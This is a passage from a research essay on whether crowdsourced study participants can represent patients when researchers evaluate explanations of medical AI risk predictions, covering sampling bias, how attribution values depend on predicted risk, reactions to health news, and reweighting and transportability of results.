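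Prolific members also report more anxiety than the public. In *Acoustic and Linguistic Features of Impromptu Speech and Their Association With Anxiety*, 31% of 1,744 participants scored above the threshold on an anxiety questionnaire, compared with roughly 10% of the general population. *Failure to account for psychiatric symptoms* found more anxiety and depression and lower well-being in three groups of psychology study participants, the largest with 43,094 people, than in UK national surveys. A positive screening result is not a diagnosis, and people may admit to more symptoms in an anonymous online survey, but studies on both platforms have reached the same finding.

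Crowdsourced participants are therefore likely to have low predicted risks for diseases of later life, but not for every condition. A model that predicts depression might well give them higher risks than it gives the general public, so a crowdsourced sample could suit researchers who want to test explanations of high-risk predictions of depression.

### Why a "representative" sample is only partly representative

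Researchers can pay for a sample that looks more like the public. Prolific's *What is my target population* describes representative samples for the UK and the US that match official population figures on age, sex and ethnicity. Prolific combines five age brackets, five ethnic groups and two sexes into 50 subgroups and fills the places in each mainly on a first-come, first-served basis.

This makes the sample older and should raise the predicted risks. But everyone from the mid-fifties upwards appears to share one age bracket, so active internet users in their late fifties can fill places that are also meant to represent people in their eighties. The quotas also don't control for education, income or illness, so a subgroup can be the right size without its members being typical.

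*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* gives an example of what quotas can miss. It compares a 2024 survey about AI on Prolific with the same survey of a nationally representative sample. The Prolific participants closely matched the census on age and sex, but they were better educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI than the representative sample. Education and experience with AI matter particularly in a study of AI explanations because both could make an unfamiliar chart easier to read.

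Herman and colleagues tried a more thorough correction. They weighted the Mechanical Turk answers to match the US population on age, gender, race and ethnicity, education, income and region, giving more weight to people from groups underrepresented in the sample. The table gives the percentage of people who said a health professional had ever told them they had each condition.

| Condition | Mechanical Turk, unweighted | Mechanical Turk, weighted | KnowledgePanel, weighted |
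|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 27% | 31% | 34% |
| Cancer | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| Diabetes | 12% | 9% | 12% |
| Depression | 35% | 29% | 20% |
| Anxiety | 28% | 26% | 21% |

Weighting removed the difference for cancer and reduced it for high blood pressure, but created one for diabetes. Depression and anxiety remained more common among the Mechanical Turk workers. Some of the remaining differences may come from careless or false answers, which weighting can't correct.

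Weighting also relies heavily on the few people from underrepresented groups. Some Mechanical Turk answers counted 30 times, whereas no KnowledgePanel answer counted more than 2.8 times. If the few older or less educated people on a platform are unusual for their group, weighting makes their peculiarities count for more.

This seems to have happened with education. People with more education usually report better health, but among Mechanical Turk workers, those with more education reported worse health on more than half of the measures that Herman and colleagues compared. The less educated workers may therefore be poor substitutes for less educated people in general.

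### From the general public to patients

Even a perfect sample of the public would contain mostly people with low predicted risks. Three separate gaps lie between a crowdsourced sample and a group of patients:

- **Between crowdsourced participants and the general public:** the participants are younger, better educated and more used to computers, and they report more depression and anxiety.
- **Between the general public and people at high risk:** most adults are unlikely to develop any particular serious disease in the next few years.
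- **Between people at high risk and diagnosed patients:** patients have experience of the disease and its treatment, and they need different predictions.

Quotas correct only for differences between crowdsourced participants and the public. About 17% of UK adults are 70 or older, so even a representative sample of 600 would include only about 100 people of that age. They would have to be divided among the versions of an explanation, and not all of them would have a high risk. Recruiting extra older people would be more efficient, as would calculating members' risks in a screening survey and inviting those at high risk.

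People at high risk still differ from patients. Someone with a high predicted risk of diabetes may feel well and not know that anything is wrong, while a person with diabetes has had blood tests, appointments and probably treatment. Patients also need different information about their future. Before a diagnosis, the model predicts whether the disease will appear, but afterwards it might predict whether the disease will get worse, as the heart failure prototype by Haas and colleagues does.

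Some members of crowdsourcing platforms are patients. For *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (2023), researchers used Prolific to recruit 51 people who had been diagnosed with diabetes at least six months earlier. All of them were in contact with health professionals and knew the risk factors for type 2 diabetes. They judged a dashboard that explains a person's risk of developing diabetes. They could say a lot about living with the disease, but because they already had it, they were not judging the dashboard as people waiting to find out whether they would get it.

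Participants with rarer conditions are harder to recruit. *Response Consistency of Crowdsourced Web-Based Surveys on Type 1 Diabetes* screened a large number of Mechanical Turk workers who said they had the disease, but still could not collect enough usable surveys.

How much each gap matters depends on the target population, the patients who would receive the explanation. A tool for routine check-ups of healthy adults needs a sample that resembles the public, while all three gaps apply to a tool for heart failure patients. Researchers need to know about their participants' health to judge how wide the gaps are, but they don't always ask about it. Materia and Smyth (2021), in *Acceptability of Intervention Design Factors in mHealth Intervention Research*, had 255 Mechanical Turk workers rate descriptions of health programmes that used phones and smartwatches, but did not assess the workers'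 health. They acknowledge that the results may not apply to patients, who might accept a more demanding programme because they are more motivated to get treatment.

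## How a person's predicted risk changes the explanation and the rating

If most people in a crowdsourced sample have a low predicted risk, their ratings can differ from patients' ratings for two reasons. First, they see different explanations, because attribution methods usually produce smaller numbers for smaller risks. Second, they may react differently, because good news about one's health is easier to accept than bad news. The first effect follows from how attributions are calculated, but the second is much harder to establish, and some of the evidence contradicts what most people would expect.

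### How attribution values depend on the predicted risk

An invented model with three inputs is enough to show the arithmetic. It is a logistic model, a common type that adds up a score for each person and converts the score into a probability:

score = −6 + 2 (if over 60) + 2 (if the person has a certain symptom) + 1 (if the person smokes)

predicted risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The baseline is a non-smoker under 60 without the symptom, who scores −6 and has a predicted risk of 0.25%. A smoker under 60 without the symptom scores −5 and has a predicted risk of 0.67%. An older smoker with the symptom scores −1 and has a predicted risk of 26.9%.

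Occlusion-1, the simpler of the two methods in the QCancer study, sets one feature to its baseline and subtracts the resulting risk from the person's predicted risk. For the young smoker, the value for smoking is 0.67 − 0.25, or about 0.4 percentage points. For the older smoker, removing smoking lowers the score to −2 and the risk to 11.9%, so the value is 15 percentage points. Smoking adds 1 to both scores, but the values differ because a change in score barely changes the probability when the score is very low and changes it a lot when the score is closer to zero.

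SHAP has a more complicated formula:

SHAP value of feature i = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here M is the number of features and S is any group of features that doesn't include i. The term f(S) is the predicted risk when the features in S have the person's values and all the others have baseline values. The sum runs over every S, including the empty one.

The factorials are only there to compute an average. The baseline person can be turned into the real person by changing one feature at a time, and the SHAP value of smoking is the average rise in risk when smoking changes, taken over all possible orders. For the older smoker, the risk rises by 0.4 points if smoking changes first, 2.9 if it changes second and 15.0 if it changes last. These positions are equally common, so the average is 6.1.

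Whatever order the features are added in, the steps lead from the baseline risk to the person's predicted risk, so the SHAP values must add up to the difference between the two.

| | Young smoker | Older smoker with the symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 0.67% | 26.9% |
| Gap from the baseline (0.25%) | 0.4 points | 26.6 points |
| Occlusion-1: age / symptom / smoking | 0 / 0 / 0.4 | 22.2 / 22.2 / 15.0 |
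| SHAP: age / symptom / smoking | 0 / 0 / 0.4 | 10.3 / 10.3 / 6.1 |

The older smoker's SHAP values add up to the 26.6-point gap, apart from rounding. The Occlusion-1 values add up to more than twice as much, because the three features strengthen one another and each one's value includes the joint effect. With either method, the young smoker's explanation has only one small value.

This depends on the baseline. Many SHAP explanations start from the average prediction in a reference group instead of the prediction for a healthy person. If that average were 10%, the young smoker would be more than nine percentage points below it, and the chart would consist mainly of bars for factors that lower the predicted risk. A low-risk person would then have plenty to read, but most of it would be about being young and having no symptoms.

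Developers can also show attributions on the scale of the score, where smoking contributes 1 for both people. This keeps the bars from shrinking, but few patients could say what a score of 1 means for them.

### What low-risk explanations look like

The explanation for Joyce Acorn, the invented QCancer patient with a predicted risk of 31.9%, shows how full a high-risk explanation can be. Rago and colleagues give these Occlusion-1 values for her:

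| Feature | Change in predicted risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | +30.8 |
| Age of 65 instead of 40 | +28.7 |
| Indigestion | +22.1 |
| Heavy smoking | +17.7 |
| Loss of appetite | +11.3 |
| Body mass index of 30.6 instead of 25 | −2.2 |

Without the difficulty swallowing, her predicted risk would be 1.1%. That is almost the same as the 1.11% predicted for Anthony King, the invented patient the researchers used to demonstrate the task, who is 56 and has lost his appetite and about 4 kg in weight. Since a risk can't fall below zero, no feature in his Occlusion-1 explanation can have raised his risk by more than 1.11 percentage points. His longest red bar therefore represents less than a twenty-seventh of the increase that hers represents.

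A reader might not notice the difference in scale, because plotting software usually fits the axis to the values, so the longest bar fills the chart whether it stands for 30 points or one. Some charts also convert attributions into shares of the total. In the invented model, smoking would then account for 100% of the young smoker's explanation and only 23% of the older smoker's, although quitting would lower the older person's predicted risk about 35 times as much. A low-risk participant may well find such a chart clear and informative without realizing how little risk the bars represent.

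The size of the risk may also affect how easily people spot their own misunderstandings. Joyce's six values add up to about 108 points, so a reader who mistakes each one for a part of the 31.9% risk could notice the error. The young smoker's single value of 0.4 is smaller than the total risk of 0.67%, so nothing contradicts the same mistake. This is an inference from the numbers alone.

Counterfactual explanations have a different problem. Suppose a doctor refers anyone with a predicted risk of 3% or more. The older smoker would have to both lose the symptom and quit smoking to fall below that threshold, which is at least a reason to investigate the symptom. The young smoker is already below it. The software can show that this person would be at high risk with the symptom, or that quitting smoking would reduce the risk from 0.67% to 0.25%. Neither is much use as advice about this disease,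 though there may be other good reasons to quit.

In *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information*, Usher-Smith, Silarova and colleagues (2017) observed how people reacted to small reductions of this kind. They interviewed 27 members of the public in and around Cambridge, with an average age of 49, and showed them their own ten-year risks of several cancers. Participants could select changes such as eating less red meat and see how much the predicted risk fell.

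Almost everyone's first reaction was that the risk was low. Everyone found it helpful to see the effect of lifestyle changes, and some intended to make one. But many did not change their plans, most often because the risk seemed too low to bother about, and the reductions were often small. A counterfactual display can therefore get high approval but have little practical use, and a satisfaction questionnaire would record only the approval.

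### Doubting unwelcome results

Reactions to the predicted risk can distort a study's findings in two ways. Suppose patients rate a chart 4 and a paragraph 6. If crowdsourced participants rate them 5 and 7, their ratings are too high but still show the paragraph's two-point advantage. If they rate both 7, their ratings don't show that advantage at all.

The best-known reaction is motivated scepticism, the tendency to examine unwelcome conclusions more critically than welcome ones. The term comes from *Motivated Skepticism* (1992) by Peter Ditto and David Lopez. Decision Science News describes one of their experiments, in which people judged a student by turning over cards with information about him. Those who liked him kept looking for something nice to say, while those who disliked him stopped after a few cards.

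In another of their experiments, participants dipped a paper strip in their own saliva to check for an enzyme deficiency and decided for themselves when the test was finished. The deficiency was fictitious and the strip never changed colour. People who believed an unchanged strip meant a deficiency waited longer before accepting the result, and were more likely to test themselves again, than people who believed it meant good health.

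Renner reports in *Biased Reasoning* that, in earlier experiments with the same invented deficiency, participants who believed they had it rated the test as less accurate and the condition as less serious than participants who believed they did not. Other researchers found similar differences with blood pressure, cholesterol and gum disease results.

A competing explanation is that people doubt surprising news, and bad news usually surprises the healthy people who take part in these experiments. Renner tried to separate the two explanations using real cholesterol tests at public screenings in Berlin. People said what level they expected before the test, and afterwards rated how likely it was that the result was wrong or only a temporary fluctuation. The analysis covered 590 people, with an average age of 45, who attended two screenings half a year apart.

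At the first screening, 413 people learned that their cholesterol was above the recommended level, and 128 of them had expected a good result. People doubted bad news only when they had not expected it. At the second screening, they doubted bad news when it contradicted their first result. They also doubted unexpected good news if their first result had been bad, but those who had expected good news accepted it whatever their first result had been.

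Only about 40% of those who attended the first screening came back for the second, but Renner found no systematic difference between them and the others in how accurate they had thought the first result was. A great advantage of the experiment is that the screening results were real. However, it used cholesterol measurements, which come without any explanation, so applying its findings to AI explanations requires a further inference.

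If people react to a predicted risk in the same way, crowdsourced studies would overestimate trust among people who feel well and learn from a screening tool that their risk is high. The error should be smaller for long-standing patients, many of whom already expect a high figure. Doubt about the prediction would probably lower the ratings of a chart and a paragraph by similar amounts, so the comparison between them would still hold. However, someone who is looking for a flaw will read more closely, which may lower the rating of a vague or careless explanation more than that of a good one.

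### Disbelieving good news

Many people find a low risk hard to accept as well. *Effect of interventions including provision of personalised cancer risk information*, a review and meta-analysis, found that 87% of people could recall the risk they had just received, but less than half believed it. Up to 71% thought their real risk was higher. Similarly, most participants in the online cancer trial had expected a much higher risk than the model predicted.

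*Testing Explanations for Skepticism of Personalized Risk Information* (2023) examined why people doubt what they are told about their own risk. The researchers recruited 356 people in places such as barbershops and churches, told them their personal risk of diabetes and other diseases, and compared the risk they remembered with the risk they believed they had. For diabetes, 42% accepted the information, 40% believed their risk was higher than the one they remembered, and 18% believed it was lower.

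The findings gave some support to motivated scepticism. People with a higher diabetes risk, and people who had stronger negative feelings about the information, were more likely to believe that their risk was lower than the figure they were given. Two other signs of defensiveness, tendencies to avoid information and to reassure oneself by thinking of one's strengths, did not alter these relationships as the theory had suggested. The more surprised people were, the more likely they were to think that their risk was higher than the figure. These are correlations, so they can't show what caused the disbelief, and the sample was 85% women.

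Participants in a crowdsourced study who have a low predicted risk may distrust an explanation because it leaves out something they think endangers them, such as an uncle's cancer. Their ratings would then underestimate the trust of people whose results match their expectations. This works against the effect of motivated scepticism, and it is not known which effect is larger for a given disease.

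A person's beliefs can also affect which of two explanations they rate higher, since only one may mention the cause they already have in mind. *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which people found nurses' health advice more credible than AI's, but the nature of the advice, such as how intuitive it was, often mattered more than who gave it. If people judge explanations similarly, they could rate a chart that confirms a popular belief above a more accurate one.

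Participants in *EUCA* (2021), a study of what end users want from AI explanations, were less interested in checking the reasons when the prediction matched their expectations, and some looked only at the prediction. Similarly, one of the Cambridge interviewees said of a risk shown in green, "I didn't even need to look at that percentage."

This should matter less for high risks, even expected ones. A participant in *EUCA* considered an 80% risk of diabetes in someone with a family history of the disease and still wanted to know which health records had mattered most, so they could change something. If low-risk participants skim, their objective comprehension will be lower than patients' and any two explanations will look more alike than they are. An attention check can catch participants who read nothing, but it probably won't catch those who skim just enough to pass.

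### Whether good news raises trust in an AI

The closest medical evidence suggests that people are less generous to an AI system when it tells them they are healthy. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* summarises five studies that compared medical recommendations from an AI and from a human. Relative to the human's recommendations, people were less willing to follow the AI's when the results were good and required no medical care than when the results were worrying. The difference came from how trustworthy the diagnosis seemed, and it was larger among people who were more anxious about their health.

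A plausible reason is that wrongly telling someone not to see a doctor is more dangerous than sending them to one unnecessarily. Many viewers of the symptom-checker videos likewise feared that the chatbot had overlooked a serious disease. The five studies compared the AI with a human, so they do not establish that people trust an AI less after good news than after bad news. They also concern the recommendation rather than its explanation, which might restore some of the missing trust.

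If the effect carries over to explanations, crowdsourced ratings of trust would be too low, since most participants receive good news. Members of crowdsourcing platforms also report more anxiety than the public, which would make the problem worse because general anxiety and anxiety about one's health often occur together.

In the COVID-19 survey by Freeman and colleagues, however, people who imagined a high risk trusted the information slightly less, as motivated scepticism predicts. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because they concern different choices and different kinds of news, but they give no reason to assume that a favourable result raises every rating by the same amount.

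The explanation itself can make a result feel better or worse. Flugstad and Windschitl (2003), in *The Influence of Reasons on Interpretations of Probability Forecasts*, gave people a doctor's probability estimate for a hypothetical operation, along with reasons for the estimate. Readers who saw positive reasons were more optimistic about the operation. A typical high-risk attribution chart lists reasons to worry, while a low-risk chart lists few such reasons or several reassuring ones. Readers may therefore be more worried by a high risk, or more reassured by a low one, than they would be if they saw only the number.

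More recent evidence of this comes from a study of an AI system. In *The Effect of Type of Explanation on Algorithm Appreciation*, Zhang, Werder and colleagues (2026) asked 611 people in the United States to assess a diabetes prediction for a hypothetical relative. Participants saw an explanation of the individual prediction, a counterfactual explanation or an account of how the model works in general. The type of explanation affected how much they valued the algorithm by changing how severe the condition seemed. The system's credibility did not explain this effect.

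If one explanation does better because it conveys severity well, its advantage may shrink when there is little severity to convey. A study of crowdsourced participants with low predicted risks would then underestimate the difference between explanations, or miss it. Zhang and colleagues also found that the effects varied with people's willingness to take risks, so even participants with identical predictions might disagree about which explanation is better.

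### Fear and personal stakes

People with a disease have more to lose from a bad prediction. British researchers studied this with a calculator that estimated the risk of heart attack and stroke for people with type 2 diabetes. Thirty-six people with the disease took part in focus groups, usability tests or individual interviews. Interviewees used their own clinical data, obtained from their GP practices, and thought aloud as they looked at seven displays.

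Most people were surprised by their results. Those who had expected worse were encouraged, while those who had expected better became anxious, and many of them argued that the result didn't apply to them. One 65-year-old man whose "heart age" came out at about 65 objected that he kept up with men 10 to 15 years younger on walks. Others cited their family history or the steps they had already taken to improve their health.

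Emotion also influenced which display people liked. A 55-year-old woman saw the same information in two displays. In the first, people like her could expect to reach about 80 before a first heart attack or stroke. In the second, they had a 50% chance of having had one by that age. She preferred the first because it gave her good news, and the second left her confused about which to believe.

This is more troubling for a study that compares explanations than a general drop in ratings, because a patient given bad news may choose the display that makes it sound least bad. Someone with a risk of 0.8% has no such reason. A crowdsourced comparison could therefore be a better guide to which display is clearer but a worse guide to which one patients will say they prefer. This is an inference, because the British study had no low-risk group for comparison and its participants had volunteered to help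 improve tools for managing diabetes.

Counterfactuals can fail to impress people even when the stakes are high, so the problem isn't limited to people at low risk. Many participants worried more about losing their sight or a limb than about a heart attack, which they considered treatable. Others thought that gaining about one year of healthy life was a poor return for four hours of exercise a week.

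Fear might make patients read an explanation more carefully or prevent them from taking it in. The interviews contain signs of both, but we can't tell from them which is more common. Distress that lasts beyond the session is a separate issue with its own ethical consequences.

### Knowledge of the disease and numeracy

An American experiment on heart risk measured several of these effects. For *Animated Randomness, Avatars, Movement, and Personalization in Risk Graphics*, Witteman, Fuhrel-Forbis and colleagues (2014) recruited 3,630 adults aged 35 to 74 with no history of heart disease or stroke through an internet survey panel. Participants entered their own data and saw their ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease in one of ten versions of an icon array, a grid in which coloured rectangles represent the people who will fall ill. The median risk was 8%, and 279 people had a risk above 30%.

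Participants then rated how big the risk felt, how worried they were and how likely they thought they were to fall ill. Witteman and colleagues averaged the answers into a perceived-risk score from 0 to 9. At the end of the survey, they asked people to recall their risk percentage and counted an answer as correct if it was within five percentage points.

Three-quarters of the participants knew someone who had died of heart problems or a stroke, and they rated their own risk higher than the other participants rated theirs (3.6 against 3.1). Some versions of the display included an avatar, a small figure that stood for the participant. Among participants who knew nobody who had died this way, the avatar raised perceived risk from 2.7 to 3.2. It made almost no difference among the rest (3.5 and 3.6), presumably because they already had a real person in mind.

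Similarly, an explanation that makes a disease vivid could impress crowdsourced participants but add little for patients. Patients' greater knowledge should also help them understand an explanation, as familiarity with migraine seems to have done in the symptom-checker experiment. But patients don't always understand the numbers that go into a model. Participants in the British diabetes study were often unsure whether their own blood sugar, blood pressure and cholesterol results were good or bad.

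Numeracy, the ability to work with numbers, clearly affected recall in the heart-risk experiment. Of the people who were more confident with numbers, 86% recalled their risk correctly, compared with 74% of the others. The less confident group also perceived their risk as higher (3.8 against 3.2). Since crowdsourced participants are better educated than the public, they will probably score better on objective comprehension than the public would. Testing on them can also hide differences between explanations, because a confident reader may understand a difficult chart as well as a simple sentence.

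Skill with numbers explains less about whether people believe a result. The study of diabetes risk in barbershops and churches found no evidence that education, numeracy or the ability to read graphs explained disbelief. Rheinberger and Hammitt (2018) reached a different conclusion in *Dinner with Bayes*, an online experiment about food poisoning. About a quarter of their participants ignored the information or revised their beliefs inconsistently, and several factors related to numerical skill helped explain who did so.

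Rheinberger and Hammitt gave people information about the average consumer, which they had to combine with what they knew about their own habits. In the diabetes study, the calculation was already done and people only had to accept the result. An AI explanation can require either task, depending on whether it gives a plain reason or a set of attributions that the reader must interpret.

### Effects on the comparison, and how large they are

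The heart-risk experiment also provides the most direct evidence that which of two displays is better can depend on a person's predicted risk. In half the versions, the coloured rectangles appeared one by one in random places before settling into a block at the bottom. The animation was meant to show that chance decides who falls ill.

| Predicted risk | Perceived risk, no random animation | Perceived risk, random animation | Correct recall, no random animation | Correct recall, random animation |
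|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7% | 3.2 | 3.0 | 83% | 85% |
| 8–30% | 3.7 | 3.8 | 79% | 76% |
| Above 30% | 4.1 | 4.6 | 76% | 64% |

A researcher who tested only people with risks below 8% would conclude that the animation was harmless and perhaps slightly helpful for recall. Among people with risks above 30%, recall was 12 percentage points lower with the animation. However, this group had a harder task, because they were told only that their risk was "more than 30%" and had to watch 31 rectangles appear. Without the participants at the two extremes, neither interaction between the animation and risk remained statistically significant.

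The avatar produced a more robust result. At risks below 8% it slightly reduced people's intention to see a doctor, from 4.7 to 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 9. At risks of 8% to 30% it increased the intention from 4.8 to 5.2, and above 30% from 4.9 to 5.8. This pattern held when Witteman and colleagues left out the extremes. They tested pictures of risk, which give no reasons for a prediction, but the effect of explanations may well depend on a person's risk too.

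The table below shows how each mechanism would probably distort the results of a crowdsourced study meant to represent people at high risk. The directions are inferences from the evidence above, because most of these experiments measured reactions to a test result or a risk rather than ratings of an explanation.

| Mechanism | Likely error in the crowdsourced result | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
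| Smaller attribution values and changes | Can go either way: a short explanation may seem clear or empty | Level and comparison |
| Patients doubt unexpected bad news | Trust too high | Mostly level |
| Participants disbelieve a low risk, or fear that the AI has missed something | Trust too low | Mostly level |
| Participants skim when the result is good and expected | Comprehension too low | Comparison: differences look too small |
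| Patients are afraid and prefer reassuring displays | Preference for reassuring displays too weak | Mostly comparison |
| Participants know less about the disease | Understanding too low; vivid displays do too well | Level and comparison |
| Participants are more numerate | Comprehension too high | Level and comparison: simple formats look less useful than they are |

A person's predicted risk may well make little difference to how they rate an explanation. Witteman and colleagues point out that, in the heart-risk experiment, people at high and very low risk differed by only 1.4 points on the ten-point scale of perceived risk. The average was 3.1 for people below 8% and 4.4 for people above 30%. If a risk many times as high makes people feel only slightly more endangered, it seems unlikely to change their opinion of a bar chart much.

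This may be partly because the researchers did not tell participants whether their risk was high or low for their age. People are poor at judging this themselves. When Usher-Smith and colleagues asked interviewees what would count as a high risk of cancer, the answers ranged from 0.5% to 60%. Many AI systems label a result "high risk", which would probably provoke a stronger reaction than a number alone.

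The gap between 3.1 and 4.4 is about 0.6 standard deviations, since individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2.1. In the QCancer study, the Prolific participants' ratings of how well they understood the text and the SHAP chart differed by less than 0.4 standard deviations. The two studies measured different things, and predicted risk should affect perceived risk more than it affects ratings of an explanation. But the differences that researchers look for between explanations are small enough that predicted risk could hide or reverse one even if it affected ratings only a fraction as much as it affects perceived risk.

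Witteman and colleagues recommend testing displays across the full range of possible risks, which can take many participants. Only 8% of their own sample had a risk above 30%, even though everyone in it was at least 35 years old. A sample of 600 with the same mix would include about 46 people at that level of risk, or 23 for each of two explanations.

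## When a crowdsourced result carries over to patients

Researchers who compare two explanations on a crowdsourcing platform usually want to know which one patients would rate higher. If the answer depends on predicted risk, a crowdsourced study and a hospital study can give opposite results even when both are well run, because they include different proportions of people at low and high risk. Statisticians would then call predicted risk an effect modifier, a characteristic on which the size or direction of an effect depends. Transportability refers to the conditions under which researchers can infer an effect in one population from its size in another.

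### How the mix of risks can reverse a result

Suppose people rate explanations A and B, and call the difference between the two average ratings the advantage of A. In any population, the average advantage is a sum over risk groups:

average advantage = Σ (share of the group) × (advantage in the group)

In the invented example below, people at low risk prefer A, people at medium risk are indifferent and people at high risk prefer B. The target shares match those of the volunteers who used Our Future Health's diabetes calculator, but all the other numbers are made up.

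| Predicted risk | Advantage of A | Share of crowdsourced sample | Share of target population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +0.5 | 85% | 27% |
| Medium | 0 | 12% | 40% |
| High | −0.8 | 3% | 33% |

Crowdsourced sample: 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0 − 0.03 × 0.8 = +0.40

Target population: 0.27 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0 − 0.33 × 0.8 = −0.13

The researcher recommends A, but the target population would on average have preferred B. The experiment had no mistakes, and people with the same risk have the same opinion in both populations. Recruiting 20,000 crowdsourced participants instead of 200 would only make the researcher more certain of the wrong answer. A would win the crowdsourced comparison even if every high-risk participant rated A 0 and B 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, because they make up only 3% of the sample.

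Clinical trials have the same problem. *Transporting Experimental Results with Entropy Balancing* (2020) points out that the average effect in a trial will probably differ from that in the target population if the effect modifiers are distributed differently there. But A can still be the better choice in both populations. If its advantage were 0.5 at low risk, 0.4 at medium risk and 0.3 at high risk, for example, the crowdsourced average would be 0.48 and the target average 0.39. The mix of risks can reverse the result only if A is better for some groups and worse for others.

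### Reweighting and what it costs

A researcher who knows the participants' predicted risks can correct for the mix afterwards by giving each answer a weight:

weight = share of the risk group in the target population / share of the risk group in the sample

A crowdsourced sample of 200 with the shares above has 170 people at low risk, 24 at medium risk and 6 at high risk. Each low-risk answer gets a weight of 0.32, each medium-risk answer 3.3 and each high-risk answer 11. If the advantages measured in the three groups are correct, the weighted average is −0.13, the same as in the target population.

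The price is precision, because a few answers now count for a great deal. A standard formula shows how much information is left:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 200² / 1,010 ≈ 40

The 200 weighted participants give about as precise an estimate as 40 people drawn at random from the target population. If each participant rates both explanations and the differences between their two ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error for a 95% confidence interval grows from 0.28 to 0.62. The interval around −0.13 then runs from −0.75 to +0.49, so we can no longer conclude from the study which explanation is better.

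The high-risk result also comes from only six people. If one of them had rated A three points higher, the weighted average would have changed from −0.13 to +0.04 and A would have won again. One person's good mood or careless reading could make that much difference.

In *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, Degtiar and Rose (2021) consider good study design the best solution, such as selecting participants by the effect modifiers. A sample of 54 people at low risk, 80 at medium risk and 66 at high risk would need no weights. If 3% of a platform's members are at high risk, a researcher would have to screen about 2,200 members to find those 66. Screening that many may be affordable if the risk model needs only a short questionnaire.

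Weighting by risk is enough only if risk is the only effect modifier that differs between the two populations. Researchers need data on all such modifiers, and *Reweighting the RCT for generalization* (2022) calls this probably the most important assumption. Age, education, numeracy and anxiety could each change which explanation a person prefers. Dividing the three risk groups by three age groups and two levels of education produces 18 groups, six of them at high risk, but the sample has only six high-risk people.

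Researchers need less information to carry over a comparison between two explanations than to carry over the ratings themselves. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) distinguishes between generalising the outcomes in each group and generalising the effect in each group, which require different assumptions. To predict how patients would rate explanation A, a researcher has to account for everything that makes patients rate more harshly or kindly than crowdsourced participants. Predicting A's advantage over explanation B only requires accounting for whatever changes the gap between their ratings.

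### Groups that are missing from the sample

Reweighting fails when a group is absent from the sample. If none of the 200 participants is at high risk, the weight for that group is 33% divided by zero, and the other participants' answers cannot replace the missing ones. Degtiar and Rose call the requirement that every group be represented "positivity of selection". *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications* (2022) uses body mass index as an example and concludes that these methods are not feasible if the trial's participants and the target population have different ranges of an effect modifier.

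The researcher can then limit the conclusion to people like those in the sample. In the invented example, people at low and medium risk make up 67% of the target population, and A's average advantage among them is +0.20. That narrower conclusion is correct but leaves out the people who probably need the explanation most.

Researchers could also assume that the trend continues. A's advantage falls from +0.5 at low risk to 0 at medium risk, so a straight line would give −0.5 at high risk and a target average of −0.03. The two explanations would seem about equally good, although B is better. Researchers can't detect this error from the data, because no high-risk people took part in the study.

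Illness is harder to correct for than risk, because reweighting by risk treats healthy people with a high predicted risk as substitutes for patients with a high predicted risk. Suppose everyone in the high-risk third of the target population already has the disease and knows its vocabulary, so that A's disadvantage among them is only 0.2 instead of 0.8. The true average is then 0.135 − 0.066 = +0.07, and A is slightly better. The reweighted crowdsourced result is still −0.13, which wrongly indicates that A is worse, while the uncorrected result of +0.40 correctly indicates that A is better, but only by chance.

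If nobody in the sample has the disease, weighting can't make the sample represent patients. Degtiar and Rose give the similar example of applying results from teaching hospitals to community clinics, where researchers can't adjust for the type of hospital because the two populations have no type in common. If some crowdsourced participants have the disease, researchers can use their answers, but those participants may be too few or too mildly ill to represent patients in a clinic.

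Both populations must also receive the same treatment, which Degtiar and Rose include among the assumptions, along with measuring the outcome in the same way. An explanation of an invented patient's risk may have the same wording as an explanation of the reader's own risk and still be a different treatment, because only the second tells readers about their own health. Weighting the participants to resemble patients does not correct for this difference.

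*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) presents a formal method for determining whether researchers can infer an effect in a new population, and which measurements they need. The method relies on the researchers' own judgement of how the populations differ, so it will not correct a mistaken assumption that illness makes no difference. The most direct check is to give the same material to crowdsourced participants and patients.

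### Definitions of medical jargon, online and in a hospital

The best comparison of this kind concerns NoteAid, a program that finds medical terms in doctors' notes and links them to definitions in everyday language. Like many AI explanations, it is meant to help lay people understand difficult medical information, though it doesn't explain predictions.

The first trial to measure NoteAid's effect with a comprehension test used only Mechanical Turk workers. In *Improving Electronic Health Record Note Comprehension With NoteAid*, Lalor, Woolf and Yu (2019) found that workers with access to NoteAid scored higher than those without help. Giving workers a link to MedlinePlus, a public website where they could look up terms themselves, made no significant difference to their scores.

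Every worker in that trial scored in the highest category on a separate test of health literacy, the ability to understand and use health information. Lalor, Woolf and Yu argued that they didn't need people with low health literacy, because they only wanted to know whether scores improved. This is reasonable if definitions help everyone about equally. But if health literacy is an effect modifier, the trial lacked the people who mattered most, and reweighting could not have made up for their absence.

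Lalor, Hu and colleagues (2021) then tested the program at Lowell General Hospital in Massachusetts, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of NoteAid in a Community Hospital Setting*. Staff approached diabetes patients and their companions in the waiting room and gave them a tablet. The researchers compared the 174 people who finished (141 patients and 33 companions) with 200 Mechanical Turk workers.

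Both groups took the same test of objective comprehension, which has 14 passages from real, anonymised medical notes. Each passage has a section in bold, and the reader chooses which of three statements is closest to it in meaning, so someone guessing would be right about a third of the time. Participants with NoteAid could move the cursor over an underlined term to see its definition.

| Participants | Correct without NoteAid | Correct with NoteAid | Gain (percentage points) |
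|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk (200) | 75.6% | 83.0% | 7.4 |
| Community hospital (174) | 64.6% | 72.7% | 8.1 |

The crowdsourced scores greatly overestimated how well the hospital group would understand the notes. Even with NoteAid, the hospital participants scored lower than the Mechanical Turk workers did without it. But the gain from NoteAid was almost the same in both groups, and a researcher needs to know the gain to decide whether to offer definitions.

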